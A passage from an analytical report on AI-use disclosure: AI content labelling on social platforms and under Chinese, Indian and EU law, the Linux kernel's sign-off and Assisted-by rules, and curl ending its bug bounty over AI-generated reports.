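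The signature protects the record from forgery but doesn't keep it attached to the picture. A screenshot saves what is on the screen as a new file, without the record. People often remove metadata this way without meaning to hide anything. Converting a file can have the same effect. In a small test, Notebookcheck converted an image from Google's Nano Banana Pro to a JPG without its metadata and gave it to six AI detectors. Two failed to recognise it as AI-made, even though Google's visible Gemini mark was still in the picture.

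An invisible watermark is harder to lose, because the AI tool hides it in the pixels or the sound, and a screenshot copies it too. Google's version is called SynthID. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies working with Google on such tools. But a watermark helps only a platform that has the matching detector, and heavy editing can damage it. The drafters of a European code on AI labels concluded that no single marking technique was good enough for content that might spread online. They therefore ask AI companies to put at least two kinds of mark on most content, in the hope that one survives (DLA Piper, *What the EU's new code of practice means*, 2026).

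Without a record or a watermark, the platform has to guess from the content. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) tested AI detectors and found that they recognised real images more reliably than fake ones. Most missed AI edits to real photographs, including an altered picture of an arrested woman that the White House had posted. All of them correctly classified a recording of a reporter reading an AI-written text as real, because the voice was human. A correct result like this can still mislead listeners about who wrote the words.

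Even when the record is intact, users see a label only if the platform displays one. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop C2PA, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read the data for internal purposes without showing it to users. On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Meta puts an "AI info" label on a post if a tool has marked its content as created with AI. If the tool marked the content only as modified with AI, Meta puts the information in a menu.

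Few people open such menus. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), Facebook displayed "AI info" labels more than 380 billion times over 29 days in October 2024, and users clicked on them or took some other action about 26 million times. That is about one action per 15,000 displays, compared with about one per 17,000 on Instagram. Many people may have read the label without clicking, but nearly everyone will miss information that takes a click to reach.

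Posts can also get labels they don't need. Meta warns that using AI in a photo editor just to resize an image or adjust its colours may leave a signal in the file. On YouTube, creators can usually remove a mistaken label by changing their answer to "No", but not if the file contains C2PA metadata. A creator who sharpened old footage with AI, which YouTube doesn't require anyone to declare, could therefore be unable to remove a label.

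### What uploaders must declare

YouTube, TikTok and Meta all concentrate on realistic content, but they draw the line in different places.

| Platform | What the uploader must declare | What is exempt | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Realistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered; AI music that is the main focus of a video | Unrealistic scenes, minor edits, AI-written scripts, a clone of one's own voice | For creators who consistently fail to disclose: a label added by YouTube, removal of content, or suspension from the programme that pays creators |
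| TikTok | Realistic AI-generated images, video and audio | Cartoon-style content | TikTok may label, restrict or remove the post |
| Meta | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that someone created or altered digitally, with or without AI | All still images; cartoon-style video | "There may be penalties" |

YouTube doesn't require a creator to declare that she cloned her own voice to narrate a holiday video. Instagram requires it for the same video, because Meta lists a realistic AI voiceover among its examples of content that needs a label. An uploader doesn't have to declare an AI-generated photograph of a flood on Instagram, though the platform's software may label it anyway. An uploader who turns the photograph into a realistic video must declare it.

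Meta's exemption for images makes more sense if the rule is meant to fill a technical gap than if it is meant to prevent deception, since a fake photograph can deceive as well as a fake video. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that a video gets the standard label only if the uploader declares it or someone refers it to Meta's policy team. The board called these mechanisms "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" for the amount of AI content. It was also concerned by reports that Meta labels only part of what its own AI tools produce.

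Dishonest uploaders have little to fear from YouTube's penalties. YouTube reserves them for creators who "consistently" choose not to disclose, and the mildest is the label the creator should have applied already. In the earlier model of disclosure, F, the penalty for hiding AI use, is therefore close to zero for a first offence. YouTube does try to reduce R, what a creator loses by admitting AI use, by promising that disclosure won't limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. But it can't promise that viewers will like the video as much, and in the model by Wu and colleagues, viewers' reaction kept creators with suspicious audiences from disclosing.

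By May 2024, more than 37 million creators had used TikTok's tool for declaring AI content (TikTok, 2024). TikTok's detection systems have since labelled more than three billion videos, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*. Calculating a compliance rate from either number would require knowing how many videos needed a label.

### How many AI-made posts get a label

Outsiders can measure how often platforms label AI-made files by posting some and counting the labels. Indicator did this with 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks in the autumn of 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool.

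In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved. The table combines Indicator's results with explanations for the gaps in labeling from *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry.

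| Platform | Share of test posts labelled, March 2026 | What its software recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from Google and OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Content from OpenAI and Meta, but not Google's C2PA records |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, but not Meta's records |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's records |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some images from Meta; apparently doesn't read C2PA records |

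LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised the output of two of the three companies, which is consistent with a score of 67% if the test files were split evenly. LinkedIn missed Meta's files because it doesn't read the simpler kind of record that Meta writes, and Pinterest missed Google's because it can't interpret the version of C2PA that Google uses. If every platform read both kinds of record in all their versions, most of these failures would disappear without any improvement in AI detection. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that the platforms "simply need the will to prioritize it".

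Instagram's result is the strangest because its owner, Meta, sits on the steering committee of C2PA. Instagram doesn't seem to read the records that Meta promotes, and Indicator found that Meta's AI tool doesn't write them either.

These audits measured how well the platforms label files automatically, so they can't show how many uploaders declare AI use. The task was also easy, because the files came from well-known companies that mark their output. Someone who wants to pass off a fake as real can choose a tool that leaves no mark, or take a screenshot to remove the mark. The labelling rate for deliberate fakes is probably lower than any figure in the table except perhaps Instagram's.

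Viewers who doubt an unlabelled picture could in theory check it themselves. Since August 2, 2026, a California law has required AI companies with at least a million users to offer the public a tool that recognises content made with their own generators. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a test of 13 companies carried out with the human rights organisation WITNESS. Seven appeared to have no such tool. Of the rest, only one had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator, although a company that knows its own watermark should find this much easier than recognising images from other companies' generators. A viewer who doesn't know which generator made a picture would have to try every company's detector.

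### Who has to label under the law

China, India and the European Union have all made labelling compulsory, but they place the duty on different parties.

| Law | In force since | Tool maker | Uploader | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | September 1, 2025 | Adds visible and hidden labels | Declares AI content | Checks files for hidden labels and shows viewers a label |
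| India's amended IT rules | February 20, 2026 | Labels content and embeds a permanent record | Answers the platform's question | If large: asks the uploader, verifies the answer and shows a label |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | August 2, 2026; for marks from older tools, December 2, 2026 | Adds machine-readable marks | Labels deepfakes and some texts, unless acting privately | No duty under this article |

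China's measures require the maker of an AI tool to put a hidden label in the file's metadata, and to add a visible one if the content could confuse the public. People who post AI content must declare it. The platform then checks the metadata and applies one of three labels. It marks content as AI-generated if the hidden label is there, as possibly AI-generated if there is no hidden label but the uploader has declared AI use, and as suspected AI-generated if there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration but the platform finds other traces of AI.

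This shows viewers roughly how strong the evidence is, which a single "AI info" label can't do. Oddly, the measures treat an uploader's declaration as weaker evidence than metadata, though few people would falsely claim that their genuine footage was AI-generated. The measures also forbid anyone to remove or forge labels maliciously. A user can ask the tool maker for a copy without the visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the tool maker must keep a record of who received it for at least six months. If an unlabelled fake then causes trouble, the authorities can use that record to start looking for the person responsible.

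India relies most on platforms. A social media service with more than five million registered users in the country must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, verify the answer by technical means, and label the content if either the answer or the check indicates that it is synthetic. Routine editing that doesn't change the meaning is exempt. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic content through can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

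This is the only one of the three laws that explicitly requires someone to test the uploader's declaration, and the threat of punishment falls on a company that regulators can find. But to confirm that a "No" is true, the platform must show that no AI was involved, which detectors can't do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 uploads are AI-made and their uploaders all answer "No". A detector that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900 would label 80 AI-made posts and 45 authentic ones, so more than a third of the labels would be wrong. A platform that fears losing its legal protection may accept that, because the rule penalizes missed fakes but gives no remedy to someone whose real footage of a police beating is labeled as AI-made.

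### The European rule and its exemptions

The EU divides labeling duties between companies that make AI tools ("providers") and those who use them ("deployers"). The European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect that they are AI-made. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which the law defines as AI-made images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

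Article 50 began to apply on August 2, 2026. A few weeks earlier, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had given providers whose tools were on the market before August 2 until December 2 to start marking their output. That grace period has ended, and it never applied to the deployers' duty to label. Nobody has to label content generated before August. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

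Article 50 does not apply to platforms that only host what others upload. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that such platforms are not deployers. The platforms are "strongly encouraged" to preserve marks and to help people detect AI content, and other EU laws may require more of them.

Many uploaders also have no duty to label. The guidelines exempt people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that the exemption ends once someone regularly earns money from the activity. A paid influencer must therefore label a deepfake that an amateur may post without a label, though both clips can reach the same audience and deceive it equally well. The exemption spares ordinary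 people from a law written for businesses, but it means Europeans can't treat a missing label as a sign that a clip is real.

The amateur's deepfake should still contain the tool maker's hidden marks. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can make them. Signatories attach digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The code doesn't name a standard for the metadata, but IPTC (2026) notes that only C2PA meets its description. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including 82 that signed the part for tool makers. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among these. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

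If Meta and Google follow the code in the same way, the mismatches that Indicator found should become rarer. But while the EU requires tool makers to mark AI-made content, Article 50 doesn't require platforms such as LinkedIn or Instagram to read the marks or tell viewers about them. China's approach seems better here, because platforms can easily check a file's metadata and only they control what viewers see.

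Under the rule for text, a publisher doesn't need to label an AI-written article if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. To rule out nominal review, the Commission says that the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, not just the spelling. Unlike the other provenance rules, this exemption in effect lets a publisher check the text instead of stating where it came from, and checking is more useful to a reader who wants accurate news.

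But the publisher doesn't have to tell readers that a review took place. An article without a label may have a human author, an AI author and a careful editor, or an AI author and a publisher who broke the rule. Requiring the editor's name on the article would make rule-breaking a little easier to distinguish from the other two cases, because a named person would have taken responsibility for the review.

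Deepfakes get no such exemption. A broadcaster that carefully reconstructs a real event with AI must still disclose the use of AI if viewers would take the result for real footage. People must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools or extra steps, so putting it in a menu would not be enough. If a work is obviously artistic or satirical, the deployer may disclose the use of AI in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

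### Origin and truth

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter. Someone had looped one moment to suggest he was touching her inappropriately. Meta left the clip up, and the Oversight Board agreed that it didn't break the company's rule on manipulated media, because nobody had used AI to alter it. A label for AI content would not have applied to it for the same reason.

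YouTube's exemptions leave the same gap. Because scripts are exempt, a creator can ask a chatbot to write a script about curing diabetes, read it to the camera and honestly answer "No" to the disclosure question. Viewers then see a real person and no label, even though the chatbot may have invented every medical claim.

Viewers nonetheless treat the label as a comment on accuracy. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published two preregistered experiments in which 4,976 people in the United States and Britain rated news headlines. They rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. These effects were about a third as large as those of labelling a headline "false".

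Altay and Gilardi traced the effect to people's assumption that an AI had written the whole headline without human supervision. A label that specified how much the AI had done might therefore do less harm to accurate content, though it would take longer to read. The experiments used headlines, and a label on realistic video could have a larger effect, because viewers would learn from it that the scene may never have happened.

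Labels can also affect how people treat unlabeled posts. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this in 2020 with warnings from fact-checkers. In their first experiment, with 5,271 participants, people who saw warnings on some false headlines rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group did. They seemed to take the missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the headline. A second experiment, with 1,568 participants, found the same pattern in what people would consider sharing. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because unmarked headlines no longer looked approved.

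Those were warnings about falsehood, so the result may not fully apply to AI labels. But the mechanism could easily be the same. Viewers who get used to seeing labels on AI videos may conclude that an unlabelled video came from a camera. Maurice Jakesch, who studies how people respond to AI-written text, told Indicator that inconsistent and incomplete labelling "may have unexpected consequences on online trust".

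A missing label is weak evidence, not enough to assume a video is real. Suppose 100 of 1,000 realistic videos are AI-made, and the platform labels a third of those, roughly TikTok's rate in the March audit. Of the 967 videos without a label, 67 are AI-made, so the chance that an unlabelled video is AI-made has fallen only from 10% to about 7%.

Labels work even less well for deliberate fakes. Suppose 20 of the 100 AI videos are meant to deceive, and their makers remove every mark. The platform labels a third of the other 80, or about 27. All 20 deceptive videos are among the 973 without a label, where they make up 2.06%, compared with 2% of all 1,000 videos. An unlabeled video is therefore very slightly more likely to be a deliberate fake than a video picked at random, because labels that depend on the uploader's cooperation filter out harmless content first.

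### Whether viewers are owed a label anyway

A label can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve anybody's accuracy, because people may have a right to know what they are looking at. The European Commission argues in its guidelines that knowing the origin of content helps people make informed decisions, and it cites personal autonomy as well as the risk of fraud. YouTube gives a simpler reason, that "viewers want to know if what they're watching or listening to is real". A person moved by a video of a soldier coming home to his daughter may feel cheated to learn that neither of them exists, even if believing the video did no harm.

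The argument for labels is strongest for realistic footage. People believe a video of a tornado approaching a city largely because they assume somebody was there with a camera. Once they know that an AI made it, the video is no longer evidence of a tornado, although there may still be one. The origin of footage should therefore affect how people judge whether what it shows is true. A real person shown in a deepfake also has a claim to have it labeled, because it shows them doing something they didn't do.

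The argument is much weaker for text. Nobody believes a claim about tax rates just because it is written down, so learning that an AI wrote it removes less of the evidence. The reader needs to know whether someone checked the number. The EU's decision to exempt reviewed text but not deepfakes fits this difference well. So does YouTube's decision to exempt scripts, although it can harm viewers looking for a diabetes cure.

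One argument against a right to labels is that they can make an honest creator's accurate work less credible. That is a real drawback, but viewers who draw a wrong conclusion from true information usually need better information, such as which part of the video the AI made. The false impression left by missing labels is harder to excuse, because the platform creates it by labelling some content and letting viewers guess about the rest. Pennycook and colleagues' result suggests marking authentic footage too as one remedy. C2PA already lets cameras sign photographs as they take them. If platforms displayed those signatures, viewers could sort posts into AI-made, camera-made and unknown, though most of what they see today would be unknown.

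## The Linux kernel's sign-off rule and AI-written code

The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, know many of their contributors well, whereas online platforms have almost no information about most of the people who upload to them. Each maintainer decides what goes into one part of the kernel and may receive changes from the same developers for years. Since 2004, everyone who contributes code has had to sign off on it.

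### What the sign-off certifies

In 2003 the software company SCO sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put SCO's Unix code into Linux. The project had no consistent record of who had submitted each piece of code, or by what right. The next year Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads it, introduced the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Contributors accept it by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name and email address to the description of each change.

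The signer certifies one of three things: that they wrote at least part of the code and have the right to submit it under the file's licence, that they built on earlier code whose open-source licence allows this, or that they received the code from someone else who certified it and haven't changed it. They also accept that the project will indefinitely keep a public record of the contribution with their name on it.

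By signing off under the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The sign-off doesn't cover quality, so a contributor can truthfully sign off code that crashes the computer. It also doesn't disclose AI use or certify that anyone has verified the code.

AI makes even the legal part of the sign-off harder to certify. A language model can reproduce code from its training data, and the person who accepts its output usually can't tell whether it did or what licence the original had. If the model wrote all the code, the signer also can't easily claim to have written part of it.

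### The policy in Linux 7.0

Kernel developer Sasha Levin raised the question at the late-2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of senior kernel developers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), attendees agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch (a proposed change), that purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write down these points but did not commit to enforcing them.

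He posted his draft that December. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, said he would accept a revised version if nobody objected, and later reported in the thread under Levin's patch that "Nobody screamed". Torvalds merged the document on February 10, 2026, as its history log shows, and it came out with Linux 7.0.

*AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, forbids AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign it off and take full responsibility for it. In the 7.0 version, contributions also "should" include an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version.

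A 2026 fix for a sound driver, listed in OpenNET's *Changelog in Linux kernel 6.12.105* (2026), has both lines. This is the end of its commit message, the description stored permanently with the change, without the email addresses and some other lines:

```
... every read of these controls fails with -EINVAL.

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-fable-5
Signed-off-by: Dawid Wróbel
Reviewed-by: Srinivas Kandagatla
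Signed-off-by: Mark Brown
Signed-off-by: Greg Kroah-Hartman
```

Wróbel submitted the fix, and the two maintainers listed below him signed off on it as they passed it on towards a release. Kandagatla's "Reviewed-by" line comes closest to a verification certificate. Under the kernel's rules, it means he examined the change and knows of no problem serious enough to keep it out.

The kernel's policy added a duty to review AI code, but the wording of the Developer Certificate of Origin stayed the same. Someone who signs off AI code without reading it therefore breaks the policy, but hasn't necessarily certified anything false. By contrast, an American lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry.

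### The rise and removal of the Assisted-by line

Developers disagreed about the line before it was introduced. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, reported that some wanted the information only in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, argued that the information mattered only during review and that putting it in the permanent record would give the toolmakers free advertising. When Levin added support for the line to the kernel's automatic patch checker, he had it check only the format, so it could not detect a missing line.

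In July 2026 Christian Brauner (2026), who maintains the kernel's file-system code, revived the dispute on the developers' mailing list with a proposal, *simplify attribution*. He wanted to shorten the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), and would have preferred to drop it, because most people outside the core group weren't disclosing their AI use anyway. Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons for naming the model. If a court ruled against a model over copyright, or if a model turned out to write a particular kind of security hole, developers could find the changes it had helped write. He didn't know whether the name would ever be useful for either purpose. But he thought the project should enforce the rule or abandon it, since a rule that everybody ignores is "less than useful".

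Some developers did include the line. Corbet counted 706 changes with it in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in the test versions of Linux 7.3 had it. That is far higher than the rate the Federal Court of Canada saw with its AI declaration.

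Nobody knows how many changes involved AI, so neither figure is a compliance rate. If AI helped with 30% of the changes in Linux 7.3, for example, about a third of those had the line. The doubling may mean that more people disclosed their AI use or that more people used AI. The counts also leave out some disclosures, because Corbet noted later that month that at least one maintainer was removing the lines from patches before accepting them.

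Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, defended the line at first because it helped him decide how to review a patch. Another developer used it to set priorities. Other contributors suggested making the line more informative. One proposed adding how much the model had done, with options ranging from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does", an admission that would be very useful to a reviewer but that few people would make.

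At the next summit, in Prague on October 8, the maintainers decided to drop the requirement, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Levin, who had written the rule, proposed removing it, and by then Kroah-Hartman supported this too. Many contributors didn't know about the rule and others deliberately left the line out, so maintainers couldn't infer anything from its absence. The current Linux kernel documentation no longer mentions the line, but it still forbids agents to sign off and makes the submitter responsible for all the code.

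Maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but now want the explanation in the cover letter, according to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). This suits reviewers, who need the information before they accept a change. LPAR objects that nobody will be able to tell later whether AI wrote faulty code. This overstates the loss, because the mailing list archive is public and many commit messages, including Wróbel's, link to the original email. But a single patch usually has no cover letter, and searching old emails is much slower than searching the code's history for one line.

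LPAR also argues that the kernel's licence will become unenforceable once nobody can separate the human parts from the AI parts, because purely AI-generated material can't be copyrighted in the United States. The licence requires anyone who distributes a modified kernel to share the source code. The concern seems exaggerated for now, since developers wrote most of the kernel before these tools existed and its history shows which parts those are.

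### Reputation as a penalty

Vlastimil Babka, another kernel developer, argued in July that nobody could enforce disclosure. A contributor can deny having used AI, and even a patch that shows every sign of AI use doesn't prove it. The rule then penalises the people who admit it, "so obviously they won't". Laurent Pinchart (2026) replied that lying also has consequences. Kernel development depends largely on trust, and maintainers who think a contributor has deceived them will demand more from that person's patches or reject them outright.

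This penalty has an advantage over a fine because it requires no proof. Courts and journals need evidence before they can sanction someone, but a maintainer can give a suspicious patch the lowest priority. Babka wanted maintainers to feel free to do this with patches that looked to them like AI slop, without fear of seeming irresponsible. But maintainers can be wrong, and an honest newcomer whose patch gets no answer may never learn why.

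Under the earlier model, the threat of having later patches rejected mainly affects contributors who plan to send many more. Suppose that checking a patch properly costs $50 worth of time, one unchecked patch in ten has a serious bug, and maintainers trace half of these bugs to the signer. A self-interested contributor then checks only if being caught would cost more than $1,000. Suppose also that each accepted patch is worth $100 to the contributor, and that after a bad one the maintainer rejects a fifth of the contributor's later patches. Someone who plans to send 100 more would lose $2,000, so they have reason to check. Someone who plans to send only one more would lose at most $100, even if the maintainer were certain to reject it. The figures are invented, but any realistic ones would still leave a gap between the two people. Developers whose employers pay them to work on the kernel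 can also risk their jobs.

The kernel's public history also makes errors easier to trace. Developers who fix a bug usually add a "Fixes" line that identifies the change that caused it. Wróbel's message has two such lines, and anyone can look up who signed the changes they refer to. The history therefore links contributors' mistakes to their names, even years later, and few courts or journals have a comparable record.

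Automatic tests catch some errors before a maintainer has to. A test system called syzbot runs the kernel on strange inputs to try to crash it, and uses AI to choose which new patches to test this way. The log *AI Trajectory* (2026) shows syzbot skipping a July patch to the format of the "Assisted-by" line because the patch changed only documentation. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that kernel developers have also introduced an AI reviewer, Sashiko. Kicinski has secured a budget for Meta's models, and he runs several leading models on each patch to filter out invented problems.

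Cafe Bedouin's *The Tag They Had to Invent* cites Sashiko's published results, in which it finds 53.6% of bugs that human reviewers had missed and developers later had to fix. If it does as well on new patches, the detection probability d rises considerably, with or without disclosure. But a reviewer that finds many bugs can also raise many false alarms, as Liu and colleagues' citation checker did, and maintainers then have to sort through the alarms.

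Even a signer with a big reputation to protect can miss errors. In October Torvalds posted ten patches meant to speed up the kernel when many processors read the same file. He said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had written the implementation and the tests under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks himself. Slashdot reports that reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that appears only when parallel operations happen in a certain order. Disclosing the tool may have helped, but the reviewers had to read the code to find the bug.

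### Projects that ban or restrict AI code

Torvalds rejects any rule against particular tools and expects contributors to understand what they are doing. Other projects have adopted such rules. Gentoo, which makes a version of Linux that users compile themselves, banned contributions made with AI language tools in 2024. According to It's FOSS, its council cited concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. The council said it could reconsider if someone showed that a tool avoided these problems.

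NetBSD, a separate operating system, treats AI-generated code as "tainted", its category for code with doubtful legal origins. Developers need written approval from the project's core group before adding it. Because they can ask for approval, the rule is not an outright ban, though Tom's Hardware counts it as one and it may come close in practice.

Gentoo's ban doesn't solve the problem of detecting AI use, and it gives people who use AI anyway a strong reason to hide it, because admitting it means rejection. The ban does save maintainers from arguing about code that openly comes from a chatbot. It may also help if someone later sues over copied code, because the project can show that it told contributors not to submit AI-generated code. Maintainers still have to review submissions for quality.

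Limiting who may submit does more to reduce the amount reviewers have to read. In January 2026 tldraw, whose drawing software has public source code, announced that it would automatically close code submissions from outside contributors, at least for a while. Like arXiv's monthly limit, this works even if people lie about AI. But outsiders with good fixes can no longer contribute them directly, and a project that depends on volunteers would eventually run out of new contributors. A company with paid programmers can cope with that more easily than Gentoo could.

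### curl's paid bug reports

The kernel's sign-off covers code, but many strangers send bug reports instead, and nobody has to sign those. The clearest figures come from curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. In 2019 the curl project began paying people who found security holes. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told The Stack that the programme uncovered about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for more than $100,000 in rewards, which is roughly $1,150 each.

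Stenberg wrote on his blog (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) that by mid-2025 curl was receiving about two security reports a week. About 20% were AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine, a much lower share than in earlier years.

In a May 2025 report that Stenberg often uses as an example, the sender announced a "novel exploit" in the way curl handles HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. In a talk covered by LWN, he complained that such reports are far too long and that senders answer questions with apologies evidently written by a chatbot.

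Honest disclosure of AI use would have helped curl very little. If Stenberg had thrown out the 20% of reports that were AI slop, the share of genuine reports would have risen only from 5% to about 6%. The remaining three-quarters of all reports were also wrong, though he suspected that AI had written some of those too.

Reports to curl jumped in January 2026. Seven arrived within sixteen hours, and the year's total had already reached 20 when Stenberg announced that he would stop paying for them, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions…*. At the previous year's pace, the whole month would have brought about nine. He wanted to remove the incentive to send junk. It's FOSS (2026) reported that the payments ended on January 31, though researchers could still report problems without pay. The project also threatened to ban people who wasted its time and to "ridicule" them publicly,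 as quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026).

Stopping payments deters strangers better than public ridicule, which works only on people who use their real names or care about their accounts. When the average reward was $1,150, a report with a 1% chance of being right was worth about $11 to its sender, and a chatbot can write one in minutes. Ending payment removes that incentive, but it also gives skilled researchers less reason to look for security holes in curl, and they may spend their time on software whose makers still pay.

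AI can also find real flaws. In May 2026 Stenberg described an Anthropic model's audit of curl, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. He found it "a little amusing" that the AI itself used that word. The maintainer considers a vulnerability confirmed once someone other than the reporter has reproduced it.

### Strangers with nothing to lose

A sign-off therefore protects well against carelessness by known contributors but does little against strangers. According to Tom's Hardware, the thinking behind the kernel's policy is that people who submit garbage won't read the documentation, so the project should concentrate on holding humans accountable. That works only for people who expect to come back under the same identity, because someone who wants one accepted patch for a job application, or who can return under a new email address, has hardly any reputation in the project to lose.

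Maintainers can ignore submissions from strangers, but they must at least glance at each one to decide whether to ignore it. In November Kroah-Hartman avoided even that work for one driver, vme_user, by deleting it from the kernel because AI-generated bug reports about it kept coming, according to Rudra (2026), in *GKH Deleted a Driver from Linux Kernel…*. He could do this because, he said, nobody used it. He couldn't delete a driver that millions of people need, even though the reports about it would be just as useless.

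AI tools can read the kernel's documentation even when careless users may not. The revised version of Levin's patch added a notice to the kernel's main introductory file requiring any AI assistant to read the policy before contributing. The current Linux kernel documentation also gives assistants a procedure for handling bugs. The assistant should try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, and stop if the bug is not real. Otherwise it must write a fix, test it and state what it could not test. It must never send anything itself. A user can tell the assistant to skip these steps, but many careless users will never think to do so.

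A reproducer is evidence that a machine can check, so it is as useful from an anonymous beginner as from someone with twenty years of accepted patches. The document warns that maintainers may ignore a report without one. Running a reproducer takes much less time than working out from a long description whether a bug exists, though the maintainer still has to judge how much the bug matters. For example, a program that can crash the kernel only when an administrator runs it may reveal a real bug that no attacker could use.

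## When a certificate filters and when it is paperwork

A kernel maintainer can run a reproducer without trusting the person who sent it. Few other rules give readers a check like this, so most depend on what signers stand to lose. The table compares the main cases. Its detection probabilities are rough judgements because hardly any court, journal or platform has measured its own. The table omits the effect on errors, which nobody has measured.

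| Case | What the signer attests | Who signs | Who checks | Detection probability | Penalty | Measured compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | A reasonable inquiry | Every filer | Opponent, then judge | Middling: opponents have a motive to look, but misquoted real cases pass a quick search | Fines of a few thousand dollars, damage to a career | Everyone signs |
| Orders of Wang and Berger | AI use or non-use; real citations if AI helped | Every filer | Opponent, then judge | High for a missing certificate, middling for a false one | Striking; under Berger, up to dismissal | No count |
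| Florida | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | Every filer, by filing | Opponent, then judge | Middling, as under Rule 11 | Reprimand up to dismissal | Automatic |
| Federal Court of Canada | AI generated content | Filers who used AI | Opponent, then judge | Low: hidden use surfaces mainly through errors | From $100 to most of the opponent's legal bill | At most four declarations in almost 28,000 filings |
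| Ontario | Authorities are authentic | Every filer of a factum | Opponent, then judge | High for a missing certificate, middling for a false one | The judge may disregard the factum | No count |
| Journals | AI use | Authors who used AI | Editors, rarely | Low: no method proves AI use in a single paper | Rejection or retraction, seldom in practice | 0.1% of papers since 2023; 5.7% on BMJ's form |
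| ICLR 2026 | AI use | Authors who used AI | A program, then area chairs | High for invented references, low for the rest | Desk rejection | 64% of submissions had a statement |
| Video and social platforms | Realistic AI content | Uploaders | The platform's software | Middling for files with a mark, low for others | Often just a label | Unknown |
| Linux kernel | The right to submit the code; until October 2026, also AI use | Every contributor | Maintainers and automatic tests | High for serious bugs, low for hidden AI use | Loss of maintainers' trust | About 10% of changes in Linux 7.3 named an AI tool |

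He and Bu came closest to measuring a policy's effect by comparing journals with and without one. But they counted AI writing, which the policies mostly allow, rather than mistakes.

### Four features that seem to help

ICLR has the strongest case for having kept faulty work out, since it rejected every paper with a confirmed fabricated reference. It could do this because software can easily look up a reference, though it can't determine whether a human "reviewed" a draft.

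An easy test isn't enough, though, because someone has to run it. Anyone can find out in a minute or two whether a court case exists, yet fabricated cases keep reaching judges because the courts left the lookup to opponents and to chance. ICLR ran a program to check the references in its submissions, and it would have found the same fabricated ones even if no author had signed anything. ICLR's rules mattered at the next step, because the conference had warned authors in advance that they would be held responsible for a language model's falsehoods.

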